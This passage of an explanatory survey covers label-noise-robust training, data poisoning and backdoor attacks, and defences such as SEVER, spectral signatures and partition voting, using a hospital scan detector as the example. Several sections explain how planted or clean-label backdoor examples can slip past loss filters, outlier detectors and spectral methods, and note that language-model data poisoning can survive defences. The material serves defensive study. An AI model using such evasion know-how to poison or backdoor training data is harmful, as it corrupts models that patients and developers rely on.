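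The reason lies in how much each loss emphasises examples that the model gets wrong. In each training step, cross-entropy multiplies an example's influence by 1/u, so an example whose label seems unlikely counts heavily. That speeds up the learning of difficult cases and of wrong labels alike. Mean absolute error gives every example the same multiplier. Zhang and Sabuncu's compromise, generalised cross-entropy, is

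(1 − u^q)/q,

with a multiplier of u^(q−1). As q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half the mean absolute error. They mostly used q = 0.7.

| Probability given to the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1.1 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 4 | 1 |

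On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent uniform noise, the compromise loss scored 87.1 per cent, against 81.9 for cross-entropy, 67.0 for mean absolute error and 85.1 for forward correction with the true matrix. When the team instead moved 40 per cent of the labels in certain classes to a similar class, it scored 76.7, against 80.1 for cross-entropy and 88.1 for forward correction. The radiologists' mistakes are also lopsided, so knowing the error rates may matter more than choosing a tolerant loss.

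*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for turning a loss that fails the symmetry condition into one that meets it, and applies the method to generalised cross-entropy.

### Shared patterns first, individual mistakes later

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks that can memorise every label first learn simple patterns shared by many examples. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains that, during training, examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while the pushes from wrong labels are inconsistent and partly cancel out.

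Early in training, a network tends to predict the true class even for mislabelled examples. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes a later phase in which the network memorises the wrong labels and loses that accuracy. Zhang and Sabuncu observed this change when they trained a network with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent label noise. The average probability it gave to wrong labels stayed small at first, then rose quickly as overfitting began.

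A misread scan with an obvious tumour shows why the early phase of training is useful. The detector has learned from about 1,700 correctly labelled diseased scans and gives this one a 90 per cent chance of disease. The scan's "healthy" label therefore has a loss of 2.30, while a correct label would have a loss of 0.11. After memorisation, the loss would be near zero whether the label was right or wrong.

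The losses for correct and wrong labels are closer together for early lesions, 45 per cent of which are marked healthy. A detector that has learned only the pattern these lesions share gives them about a 55 per cent chance of disease, so the loss is 0.60 for the correct labels and 0.80 for the wrong ones.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared networks trained on labels from people with networks trained on artificial label errors at the same rates. The networks memorised the human errors more easily, apparently because people tend to mislabel images that are ambiguous or misleading.

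### Selecting and relabelling examples

Small-loss selection uses the early phase. The hospital trains on the whole archive for a few passes, then ranks the scans in each batch by loss. If it expects 5 per cent of labels to be wrong, it updates the network only on the 95 scans in every 100 with the lowest loss. Zhang and Sabuncu built a similar rule into a truncated version of their loss, which ignores an example if the network gives its recorded label a probability below one half. On the CIFAR-10 test with labels moved to similar classes, truncation raised accuracy from 76.7 to 82.3 per cent.

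A network that chooses its own training data by keeping low-loss examples can reinforce its own mistakes. If it wrongly learns that a certain shadow on a medical scan is harmless, correctly labelled diseased scans with that shadow have a high loss, so it stops learning from them. *Co-teaching* (2018) trains two networks side by side to reduce this risk. Each selects the low-loss examples in a batch, and the other updates on them. The networks start from different random weights, so they make different early mistakes, and neither trains directly on its own bad choices. At first they keep every example, then gradually reduce the share to the expected share of correct labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee.

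Co-teaching works well at moderate noise levels but can fail badly at high ones. *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026) reports that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.1 per cent with 20 per cent random noise and 85.1 with 60 per cent, but only 44.2 with 80 per cent. At that highest level, plain cross-entropy scored 59.3 and generalised cross-entropy 70.6. These baseline results come from earlier papers, so differences of a point or two mean little.

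Discarding a scan because of its label also wastes the image. DivideMix, which Junnan Li, Richard Socher and Steven Hoi introduced in 2020, keeps the image and replaces the label:

1. Train two networks briefly on all the examples.
2. For each network, fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses. An example's probability of belonging to the low-loss curve, w, serves as the probability that its label is correct.
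3. Keep the labels of examples with a high w and remove the labels of the rest. Each network trains on the split that the other one produced.
4. Replace each kept label with a blend, giving weight w to the recorded label and 1 − w to the network's own prediction. Give each unlabelled example the average prediction of the two networks.
5. Train on mixtures of pairs of examples and their labels, then return to step 2.

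A misread scan with an obvious tumour would probably lose its "healthy" label in step 3 and get one close to "diseased" in step 4. If a scan shows a rare disease that neither network has learned to recognise, the same procedure could replace a correct label with a wrong one.

Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to audit benchmark labels, looks for mislabelled examples before the final model is trained. The hospital could split its archive into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model could have memorised the labels it was checking. It would then set the threshold for each class at the average probability predicted for that class among examples labelled with it. If scans recorded as diseased averaged a disease probability of 80 per cent, a scan recorded as healthy with a disease probability of 92 per cent would count as a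 likely mistake, but an early lesion at 55 per cent would not. Counting the likely mistakes gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong in each direction, and the hospital could remove or recheck that many scans before training a new model.

The share of labelling mistakes that confident learning finds depends on the variant and on the pattern of the mistakes. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) compared variants with 20 per cent of labels wrong. When the mistakes were scattered evenly over the other classes, one variant missed 4.7 per cent of them on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 per cent on CIFAR-100. When they were consistent, with every mistake in a class leading to the same wrong label, it missed 13.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 31.0 per cent on CIFAR-100. A second variant missed more in every case, but it did no worse on consistent mistakes than on scattered ones. On CIFAR-10 it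 missed 24.5 per cent of the scattered mistakes and 15.6 per cent of the consistent ones, and on CIFAR-100 it missed about 40 per cent of each. Another detection score, set to the first variant's operating point, missed less than 2 per cent of the consistent mistakes on both datasets.

### Results on labels from people

The standard benchmark for real labelling errors is CIFAR-10N, in which three people labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. Its "aggregate" set uses the majority label and has about 9 per cent errors. Its "worst" set uses a wrong label whenever any of the three people gave one, and has about 40 per cent errors. CIFAR-100N has one human label for each CIFAR-100 training image, and both datasets keep clean test labels.

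Two recent comparisons, *ε-Softmax* (2025) and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), reported these accuracies:

| Source | Training loss | Aggregate | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ε-Softmax* | Cross-entropy | 87.8 | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| *ε-Softmax* | Forward correction | 88.2 | 79.8 | 57.0 |
| *ε-Softmax* | Generalised cross-entropy | 87.9 | 80.7 | 56.7 |
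| *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions* | Cross-entropy | 85.1 | 61.8 | 49.7 |
| *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions* | Generalised cross-entropy | 87.3 | 75.3 | 51.6 |
| *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions* | The paper's own loss, BEF | 90.1 | 82.0 | Not given |

On the worst labels, generalised cross-entropy improves on cross-entropy by 3 points in the first comparison and by more than 13 in the second. The experiments differ in several ways, but the difference between these gains is probably due in part to how *ε-Softmax* reports results. It gives each model's accuracy at the pass through the data where test accuracy was highest, before memorisation has reduced it further. A hospital cannot stop training at that point unless it has correctly labelled scans with which to detect the peak.

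Newer loss functions have produced larger gains on CIFAR-100N. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 62.2 per cent for its own method, ANTIDOTE, and 61.8 for the loss proposed in *ε-Softmax*, against the same 55.5 for cross-entropy. These are also best-pass figures, and in each paper the researchers tuned and tested their own method.

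When most labels are already correct, fixing the rest improves accuracy little. In *Step-E* (2025), a network trained on the aggregate labels scored 83.9 per cent. Automatic cleaning during training raised this to 85.3, and training on entirely correct labels gave 85.9. The figures come from one run, but they suggest that a hospital with 5 per cent errors should not expect a large rise in average accuracy from any of these methods. The benefit would have to come from particular groups, such as patients with early lesions, and an average over ten everyday categories is weak evidence about them.

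### When some of the wrong labels are planted

These benchmarks do not include an attacker. Natarajan and colleagues describe label noise as the work of an adversary, but their guarantee assumes that each label flips independently, at a rate that depends only on its true class. An attacker who chooses which scans to mislabel can violate that assumption while barely changing the fraction of labels flipped in each class.

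Suppose all 50 planted scans show the same rare sign and have the wrong label. They raise the archive's overall share of wrong labels from 5 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. If the archive also holds 60 genuine scans with that sign, all correctly labelled, then 50 of the 110 labels for the sign, or about 45 per cent, are wrong.

Loss correction can turn this into a successful attack. Imagine that the sign is harmless and the attacker marks the planted scans diseased. A model that treats these scans as a separate group and trains on the recorded labels would still follow the 60 correct ones. But under the hospital's matrix, diseased scans often lose their label and healthy scans rarely receive the wrong one. The corrected model therefore calls a group diseased as soon as 43.75 per cent of its recorded labels are "diseased". Here the figure is 45.5 per cent, and the model would diagnose disease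 in healthy patients. (If the sign does indicate disease and the attacker marks the planted scans healthy, the same correction works in the hospital's favour.)

A model trained with mean absolute error learns the majority label, so 60 correct labels outweigh 50 wrong ones. But if the sign indicates disease and the radiologists misread just six of the 60 genuine scans, there are 54 labels for "diseased" and 56 for "healthy". At their average error rate, they would misread nine. A backdoor works even if the radiologists make no mistakes, because only the planted scans carry the corner mark and all of their labels are wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem requires an error rate below one half for every kind of scan, so it covers neither case.

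Selecting examples by their loss can favour the attacker more directly. If the attacker adds 50 near-copies marked healthy to the hospital's 40 genuine scans of a rare tumour, a network that has learned only what the 90 scans have in common gives each a 44 per cent chance of disease. The genuine labels then have a loss of 0.81 and the forged ones 0.59, so a filter that removes high-loss examples would remove the genuine cases first, and DivideMix might relabel them as healthy.

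Planted scans with a corner mark can also reach a low loss early, because the mark is the sort of shared pattern that networks learn first. In the simplified detector described earlier, where a single weight responds to the mark, a planted scan's loss falls from about 4 to about 0.7 after one pass through the archive and about 0.2 after two. A misread scan with an equally obvious tumour and no mark still has a loss of 4. If the hospital starts selecting low-loss scans after two passes, it will discard the misread scan and keep the planted one.

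A real network learns about the disease and the mark at the same time, so there may be a short period when it recognises the disease but has not yet learned the mark. A filter applied then could catch the planted scans, but the hospital would have no obvious way to identify that period without knowing what the mark is.

Using a second network or held-out predictions does not solve the problem. Co-teaching trains both networks on the same mark with the same label. In confident learning with five parts, each model trains on about 40 of the planted scans and learns to classify the other ten as healthy, matching their recorded labels. If the attacker plants correctly labelled healthy scans with the corner mark, there are no wrong labels for these methods to find.

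## Limiting the influence of outlying examples

Methods that look for wrong labels can miss planted examples that agree with one another. Robust statistics instead limits how far any small group of examples can move the result. The median is the simplest example. Suppose 95 readings average 10 and an attacker adds five readings of 110. The mean rises to 15, or to 64.5 if the added readings are 1,100. The median hardly moves in either case because it depends on how many readings lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If the original 95 readings follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the five planted ones shift the median by about 0.07 standard deviations, however large they are.

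### Why medians fail in high dimensions

The median can be extended to a scan, which consists of thousands of numbers, by taking the median of each number separately. If the attacker controls a share ε of the data, each median is wrong by an amount of order ε, measured in standard deviations. Over d measurements, these errors combine to a distance of √(d × ε²), or ε√d. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can be just as far off. The Tukey median, which considers every direction at once, keeps the error at order ε but is NP-hard to compute in general.

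Deleting the most distant points doesn't work either, because planted points can lie no farther out than genuine ones. Genuine Gaussian points in d dimensions typically lie about √d standard deviations from their centre, which is 100 when each example has 10,000 measurements. If 1 per cent of the data is planted at that distance in the same direction, it shifts the mean by a whole standard deviation. Planted points scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from genuine ones, but their effects on the mean mostly cancel out. A defence therefore needs to find only the planted points that shift the mean in the same direction.

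### Finding the direction of excess variance

Planted points that pull together increase the variance in the direction of their pull. If a share ε of the data moves the mean by δ, those points must lie about δ/ε from the true mean in that direction. They therefore add roughly

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance. In the example above, δ is 1 and ε is 0.01, so the planted points add 100 to an honest variance of 1.

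Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, used this fact to build some of the first efficient estimators whose error does not grow with the number of dimensions. Their filter works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the points and their covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together.
2. Find the direction in which the points vary most.
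3. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would produce, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, find a distance along that direction beyond which there are far more points than a bell curve allows, and remove those points.
5. Return to step 1.

Step 4 removes some honest points too, but the proof guarantees that they are less than a third of the points removed each time.

For Gaussian data with a known covariance matrix, the filter's error is about ε√log(1/ε), using natural logarithms. It can't easily do better because honest data also has extreme points. The most extreme share ε of a Gaussian sample accounts for roughly ε log(1/ε) of its variance, so planted points that add no more than this are hard to distinguish from honest ones. Setting δ²/ε equal to ε log(1/ε) gives the error. With 1 per cent of the data planted and 10,000 measurements, the errors compare as follows,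 in standard deviations and with constants omitted:

| Method | Order of error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each measurement | ε√d | 1 |
| Filter, if only the variance is bounded | √ε | 0.1 |
| Filter, Gaussian data | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
| Lower limit for any method, Gaussian data | ε | 0.01 |

Collecting more data does not remove the limit in the last row. Two Gaussian distributions whose means differ by about ε overlap so much that an attacker can make them identical by adding points to each. Kearns and Li's proof, described earlier, used the same idea.

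The guarantees also require a lot of data. For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and Kane give a sample size of order d/ε², which is 100 million points in this example. If the analyst assumes only bounded variance, the requirement falls to about d/ε, or a million points. The hospital's attacker controls about 0.5 per cent of the archive, so even the weaker guarantee requires around 200 scans for each measurement. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the hospital would have to reduce each of its 10,000 scans to at most about 50 measurements before filtering.

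Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues report in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) that a direct implementation of the filter removed no outliers in many realistic tests. They then adjusted the cut-off automatically until the filter discarded between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share of planted points. In simulations with 10 per cent planted data and 100 to 400 dimensions, the adjusted filter's error was almost identical to that of an average over the honest points alone, while the geometric median's error grew with the number of dimensions.

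### SEVER: filtering gradients

Training a model also depends on a mean. Each example has a gradient, which lists how its loss would change with each of the model's weights, and training stops when the average gradient is close to zero. Planted examples change the trained model by shifting that average. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, therefore applied the filter to gradients. Their algorithm, SEVER, has four steps:

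1. Train the model in the usual way.
2. Compute every example's gradient at the trained weights and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each example by its squared distance along that direction.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and return to step 1.

If the gradients of the uncorrupted examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, SEVER finds weights at which the true average gradient is no larger than about σ√ε, regardless of the number of weights. If the loss is convex, as it is for linear regression, those weights are close to the best ones. For a neural network, the guarantee means only that the loss surface is nearly flat at that point, which can also be true of a poor model.

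The experiments used linear models. To mislead a spam filter, the team planted 1 per cent outliers in a set of 4,137 training emails. SEVER's error was 7.3 per cent under the worst attack, against 13.4 to 20.5 per cent for six alternatives. Without planted data, the error was 3 per cent. In a drug-design task with 10 per cent outliers, the mean squared error was 1.42 for SEVER and between 1.51 and 2.33 for the alternatives. On clean data, it was 1.23.

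SEVER did worse when 3 per cent of the emails were outliers, with an error of up to 13.5 per cent. The model already classified some planted emails as the attacker had labelled them, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them. Removing other outliers changed the model, which made the remaining ones detectable. The high errors came from six of the 48 attacks tested at that level, and a third round of filtering reduced all six to 7.4 per cent or less. A hospital that does not know which attack it faces would not know how many rounds of filtering it needs.

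In the drug-design task, the attacker planted points whose combined effect on the weights offset that of the honest data. The best-fitting model then predicted zero for everything, although no planted point looked unusual by its loss or its distance from the mean. Most of the alternative filters did worse than no filter, because they deleted mainly honest data and so gave the remaining planted points more influence.

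### Trimmed loss: dropping the worst-fitted examples

A simpler rule drops the examples that the model fits worst. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) train a model on all the data, keep a chosen share of the examples, those with the lowest loss, retrain on them, and repeat. Their method resembles the small-loss selection described earlier, but it selects from the whole dataset instead of one batch at a time.

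For the 100 readings, the first estimate is the mean, 15. A reading of 10 then has a squared error of 25, while a reading of 110 has a squared error of 9,025. Dropping the five readings with the largest errors brings the estimate back to 10 in one round.

Shen and Sanghavi proved that the method converges for linear models when the attacker can change outputs but not inputs. The clean share of the data must be above a certain threshold, and the method must keep a smaller share of the data than is clean. Under these conditions, each round at least halves the distance to the correct model, even if the bad outputs are arbitrary, until ordinary measurement noise limits further progress. The remaining error may not shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

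They also tracked how networks learn clean and corrupted examples in four settings. In one, 250 CIFAR-10 images contained a backdoor trigger, and early in training the network fitted the clean images better than those with the trigger. This supports the earlier suggestion that there is a short period when a detector recognises the disease but has not yet learned the mark.

The timing matters because planted examples that reinforce one another can have a lower loss after training than genuine ones. In Diakonikolas and colleagues' tests on simulated data, when 1.5 per cent of the data were outliers, a filter that removed high-loss examples after training left an error of over 30 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent on clean data. SEVER's error never exceeded 9.05 per cent, even under the attacks that raised it most.

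### Spectral signatures: looking for backdoors in learned features

A backdoor may be hard to find in the pixels of an image and much easier to find inside the network. A network learns to amplify whatever helps it predict the recorded labels, and a trigger predicts them very well. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the resulting pattern in the network's features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes for each image:

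1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each label, collect the features of every image with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction of greatest variation and score each image by its squared distance along it.
4. If the attacker may have planted up to k images, remove the 1.5k highest-scoring images from each class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 planted images were enough to make a network misclassify more than 90 per cent of test images that carried the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92 to 93 per cent. After filtering and retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. The planted images were detectable in the network's features. Adding aeroplanes labelled as birds raised the largest singular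 value of the bird class, a measure of its spread in the widest direction, from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding cars labelled as cats raised the figure for cats from 1,017 to 1,884. The same test on raw pixels did not work.

The method's theory requires the planted and honest examples in a class to be far apart. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, separation is guaranteed when the distance between their average features is at least

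σ√(6/ε),

where ε is now the planted share of that class. For 250 planted images among about 5,000, the distance is 11σ. At the hospital, 50 planted scans marked healthy would join 8,100 others with that label, and the required distance would be 31σ. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and the team did not try to find the smallest possible constant, but it shows that small attacks are harder to detect by this method.

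The hospital also has to guess how many scans the attacker planted. If it guesses 50, it removes 75 scans from each class, and at least 100 of those 150 scans are genuine. If it guesses 500, it removes 750 from each class, including about 39 per cent of the 1,900 scans recorded as diseased.

### Use on larger models and its costs

Li and colleagues still list SEVER, trimmed loss and spectral signatures among the defences against poisoning in their 2026 survey. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process program code. Every attack it tested succeeded every time, even when only 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned. The attacks could also mislead developers into preferring the poisoned model to a clean one.

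The computing resources a filter needs depend on what it examines. SEVER needs a gradient for every example. For a network with 10 million weights and the hospital's 10,050 scans, storing those gradients would take about 400 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The spectral signatures method needs only about 20 megabytes if it uses a layer that produces 512 features per scan. However, it still trains the network twice, and SEVER retrains it after every round.

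Retraining is a minor expense for a hospital's detector but a serious one for a large language model, because a second pretraining run roughly doubles its largest development cost. Pretraining text also has no class labels, so a developer would have to find another way to divide it into groups before looking for an unusual direction in each. The method is more practical for fine-tuning data, because the datasets are smaller and retraining costs less.

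### What gets past a filter

Planted points can escape a filter by staying within the normal range, but this limits how far they can shift an average. If 0.5 per cent of the data lies three standard deviations out in one direction, it moves the mean by only 0.015 standard deviations. The filter's guarantee still holds when some planted points remain, as long as they have little effect on the mean.

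A backdoor can work without shifting an average by much. In the simplified detector described earlier, 50 marked scans train one weight that genuine scans never affect. Tran and colleagues tried robust-optimisation techniques designed to withstand general data corruption and found that these could not reliably detect backdoor examples. One possible reason is that gradients shrink as a network fits its data, and are close to zero for both planted and honest examples once it has memorised its training set. This leaves little difference for SEVER to detect.

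Spectral signatures fail when the planted examples' features resemble those of honest ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on such an attack, with the poisoned class known in advance. The method found none of the planted images for most pairs of classes, and about half of them for one pair. An attacker who plants correctly labelled scans that resemble healthy ones could evade detection in the same way.

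Attackers can also design their examples to evade the filter. Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang studied data sanitisation, the removal of suspicious examples before training, and showed that attackers could bypass several common outlier detectors. A detector that performs well against existing attacks may therefore fail against one designed to defeat it. Diakonikolas and colleagues used Koh and colleagues' attacks in the spam experiments, which makes SEVER's results there more convincing. They searched for the attack settings that hurt SEVER most, but the attacks themselves were not designed specifically to beat it. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported that poisoning of language-model training data can survive a wide range of data-level defences.

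### Rare cases that look like outliers

The same filter can delete the examples a hospital most needs. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their filter on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, with artificial noise added. Without the noise, a two-dimensional summary of the data resembles a map of Europe. The filter removed most of the noise and largely restored the map, but it also removed some genuine people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people came from Turkey, so they looked like outliers in a mainly Western European sample.

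The rare sign from the previous section, with its 60 genuine scans marked diseased and 50 planted ones marked healthy, poses the same problem. Imagine that the filter measures each scan's distance from the centre along the direction of greatest variance. In standard deviations, ordinary scans average 0, genuine scans with the sign average 4, and the planted ones average 5 because they are slightly exaggerated. If each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the expected results are:

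| Remove scans beyond | Genuine scans with the sign that remain | Planted scans that remain | Other genuine scans removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 27 |
| 4 | 30 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 59 | 42 | 0 |

A cut-off of 3 removes almost all of the attack but leaves the detector only ten examples from which to learn the sign. A cut-off of 5 keeps most of the genuine examples but leaves one in three of the sign's labels wrong. If the attacker copies the genuine scans more closely, both groups average 4, and every cut-off removes the same proportion of each.

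Filtering can delete these scans even when nobody has attacked the archive. The 60 genuine scans alone add about 0.096 to the variance in that direction, while the allowance of ε log(1/ε) is only about 0.026 for a corruption rate of 0.5 per cent. If we ignore constants, the filter would therefore flag the rare sign as tampering.

This would not violate the theory. Diakonikolas and Kane analyse a version of the filter that removes points at random according to their scores. They guarantee that, with probability at least two-thirds, no more than a fraction 6ε of the original honest data is missing at any stage. When ε is 0.5 per cent, that limit is 300 of the hospital's scans, so the filter could delete all 60 scans with the sign and still meet the guarantee. Losing them would change the average scan very little, but patients with that sign would go undiagnosed.

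Filtering each label separately, as spectral signatures do, can make this worse. The planted scans are all in the healthy class, but the method also removes 75 scans from the diseased class. If the rare sign is the most unusual feature there, those 75 could include all 60 genuine examples. Trimmed loss carries a similar risk. Shen and Sanghavi analysed data from several groups that each follow a different linear rule. If their method starts close enough to one group's rule and keeps fewer examples than that group contains, it converges to that rule and treats the other groups as bad data. Halder and colleagues' regression model involves the same compromise, because its cap on each example's influence also discards rare but informative genuine data.

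Removing unusual examples can also improve a model. In the drug-design experiments, when the team planted only a few outliers, every filter led to a lower error than ordinary training on the original data, probably because the filters also removed natural outliers already in the dataset. A natural outlier might be a faulty measurement or a rare but valid case, and its distance from the other points does not show which.

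The hospital could have specialists examine the flagged scans before it deletes any. At three minutes each, 150 scans would take seven and a half hours. The specialists could keep the genuine scans that show the rare sign and correct the labels on the planted ones marked healthy, but checking labels would not expose clean-label poisoning.

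## Guarantees against a limited number of planted examples

A certificate is a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has thought of, whereas a filter may fail against an attack designed to evade it. For the hospital, the size is the number of scans an attacker may have planted. Some certificates limit a model's average loss over all patients, but this does not guarantee that the attack left a particular patient's prediction unchanged. Other certificates do provide that guarantee.

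### A limit on the average loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a defender who removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the defence and all n clean examples, and adds εn examples. Planted examples that the filter removes do nothing, so only those that pass it matter. For any model θ, let

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example that passes the filter).

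Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and planted data together. That total can't exceed the total for any model θ, which is at most n × U(θ). Because losses are never negative, the trained model's total loss on the clean data alone can't exceed n × U(θ) either. This limit holds for every θ and is tightest for the θ with the lowest U(θ).

Suppose a detector has an average loss of 0.05 on the hospital's 10,000 genuine scans and a loss of at most 4 on any scan that passes the filter. With 50 planted scans, ε is 0.005 and the limit is 0.05 + 0.005 × 4 = 0.07. Under the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, every error has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most 7 per cent. Without a filter there would be no such limit, because an attacker could plant scans with arbitrarily large losses.

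To find a model with a low U, the algorithm repeatedly finds the allowed example that the current model fits worst, then adjusts the model to fit it better. Together, these examples form an attack. If the loss is convex, the damage from this attack approaches the calculated limit as the dataset grows, so on large datasets the limit overstates the possible damage only slightly.

The certificate depends on the assumptions that the loss on the training data is close to the loss on new cases and that the filter does not remove clean examples that strongly affect the model.

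Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that removes examples too far from the centre of their class. They first gave it the true centres, which a real defender would not know. With planted examples equal to 30 per cent of the clean data, they certified error rates of at most 7 per cent for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10 per cent for telling dogs from fish. The worst attack they found caused an error of 4 per cent. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and planting 3 per cent raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gave the attacker many ways to build harmful examples that passed the filter.

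The results were worse when the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data. The image tasks were still safe with up to 5 per cent planted, but at 30 per cent the attacker could move the estimated centres and so change which points the filter removed. The error rose from 1 to 40 per cent for the digits and from 1 to 22 per cent for the dogs and fish.

The calculation also needs the clean data, which the hospital cannot separate from the planted scans. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, rather than for certifying a model already in use. The calculation does not cover neural networks because their losses are not convex.

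### Voting across partitions

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a guarantee for individual predictions that does work with neural networks. If the hospital used 250 models, the method would run as follows:

1. Assign each scan to one of 250 groups by a fixed calculation on its own contents, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train a separate model on each group, which has about 40 scans. Fix the order of the scans and the random seed, so that the same group always produces the same model.
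3. Run all 250 models on the new patient's scan and return the most common answer, with a fixed rule for ties.

A planted scan enters only one group and can't move any other scan to a different group, so it changes at most one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the winner and may give one to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction can therefore withstand

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2

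planted scans, rounded down. (If the tie rule favours the runner-up, subtract one vote from the gap first.)

Fifty planted scans can change at most 50 votes, which shifts the gap between the two vote counts by at most 100. If the models vote 176 to 74 for "diseased", the gap is 102 and the planted scans cannot change the diagnosis. At 175 to 75, the attacker could force a tie.

The hospital only has the attacked archive, but the argument also works in reverse. Removing the 50 planted scans would change at most 50 votes, so if the count is 176 to 74, the clean archive would have led to the same diagnosis. Each genuine scan the attacker deletes also uses up one unit of the tolerance, and each scan the attacker alters uses up two, because the altered version may land in a different group.

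Blum and colleagues' method, described earlier, also takes a vote across blocks of data, but they use it to bound the attackable rate over all patients. Levine and Feizi calculate a separate tolerance for each patient from the votes cast.

The guarantee extends to backdoors, under a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. The certificate for a scan with the corner mark shows that models trained on clean data would have given the same answer for that scan, so it protects the patient only if the mark could not fool those models.

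The tolerance cannot exceed half the number of models. To certify a prediction against 250 planted documents, the number found to be enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer would have to train at least 500 language models, each on at most a five-hundredth of the text.

### What the vote costs

Each of the hospital's 250 models learns from about 40 scans, of which about eight show disease and two have the wrong label. The two wrong labels do more damage than they would in a larger training set, where correct labels for similar scans would outweigh them.

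Label noise therefore weakens the protection against poisoning. If each model is right about a certain kind of scan with probability a, the expected gap is 250(2a − 1) votes, and the vote can withstand about

250(a − ½)

planted scans. At 75 per cent accuracy that is 62 scans. If the wrong labels reduce accuracy to 70 per cent, it is 50, and a slightly unlucky vote would leave the patient without a guarantee against the hospital's attacker.

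The problem is worse for rare diseases. The archive's 40 scans of the rare tumour can reach at most 40 of the models. If the other 210 classify the tumour as healthy, a patient who has it gets a vote of at least 210 to 40 for "healthy", with a certificate against at least 84 planted scans. The certificate is valid even though the diagnosis is wrong, because it proves only that the attack did not change the answer. Balcan and colleagues give the extreme example of a learner that ignores its training data and always gives the negative answer. No attack can change its predictions, so all of them qualify for this kind of certificate.

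Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that are both classified correctly and certified against an attack of a given size. On CIFAR-10, 50 models together classified 70.2 per cent of test images correctly without an attack, far below the accuracy of one ordinary network. Half of the test images were classified correctly and certified against nine added or deleted training images. With 250 models, the number of added or deleted images fell from nine to five, because each model was right only 35 per cent of the time.

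MNIST could be split into much smaller parts. With 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 digits and right about half the time, the vote was correct for 93.4 per cent of test digits, and half of those digits were certified against 509 planted examples.

If the attacker can change labels but not images, all the models can share features learned from all the training images without using their labels. Levine and Feizi's version of this method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels while keeping 89 per cent accuracy. The hospital can't use this guarantee, because its attacker adds scans, and a planted scan could affect the features that all 250 models share.

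### Stronger certificates from fewer models

The voting certificate assumes that one planted example or changed label is enough to reverse any model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand and then find the fewest changes an attacker needs to alter the outcome of the vote.

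Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and ties go to the current winner. The ordinary certificate guarantees the prediction against up to three changed labels. But if reversing any one model's vote takes 20 changed labels, an attacker must change 80 labels to reverse the four votes needed, so the prediction is safe against up to 79.

On CIFAR-10, this method with ten models certified the median test image against up to 26.5 per cent more changed labels than ordinary voting did with 1,000 models. Each model trains on about 5,000 images instead of 50, so an occasional wrong label does less harm. However, the method covers only changed labels, and its exact calculation applies to an idealised, infinitely wide network.

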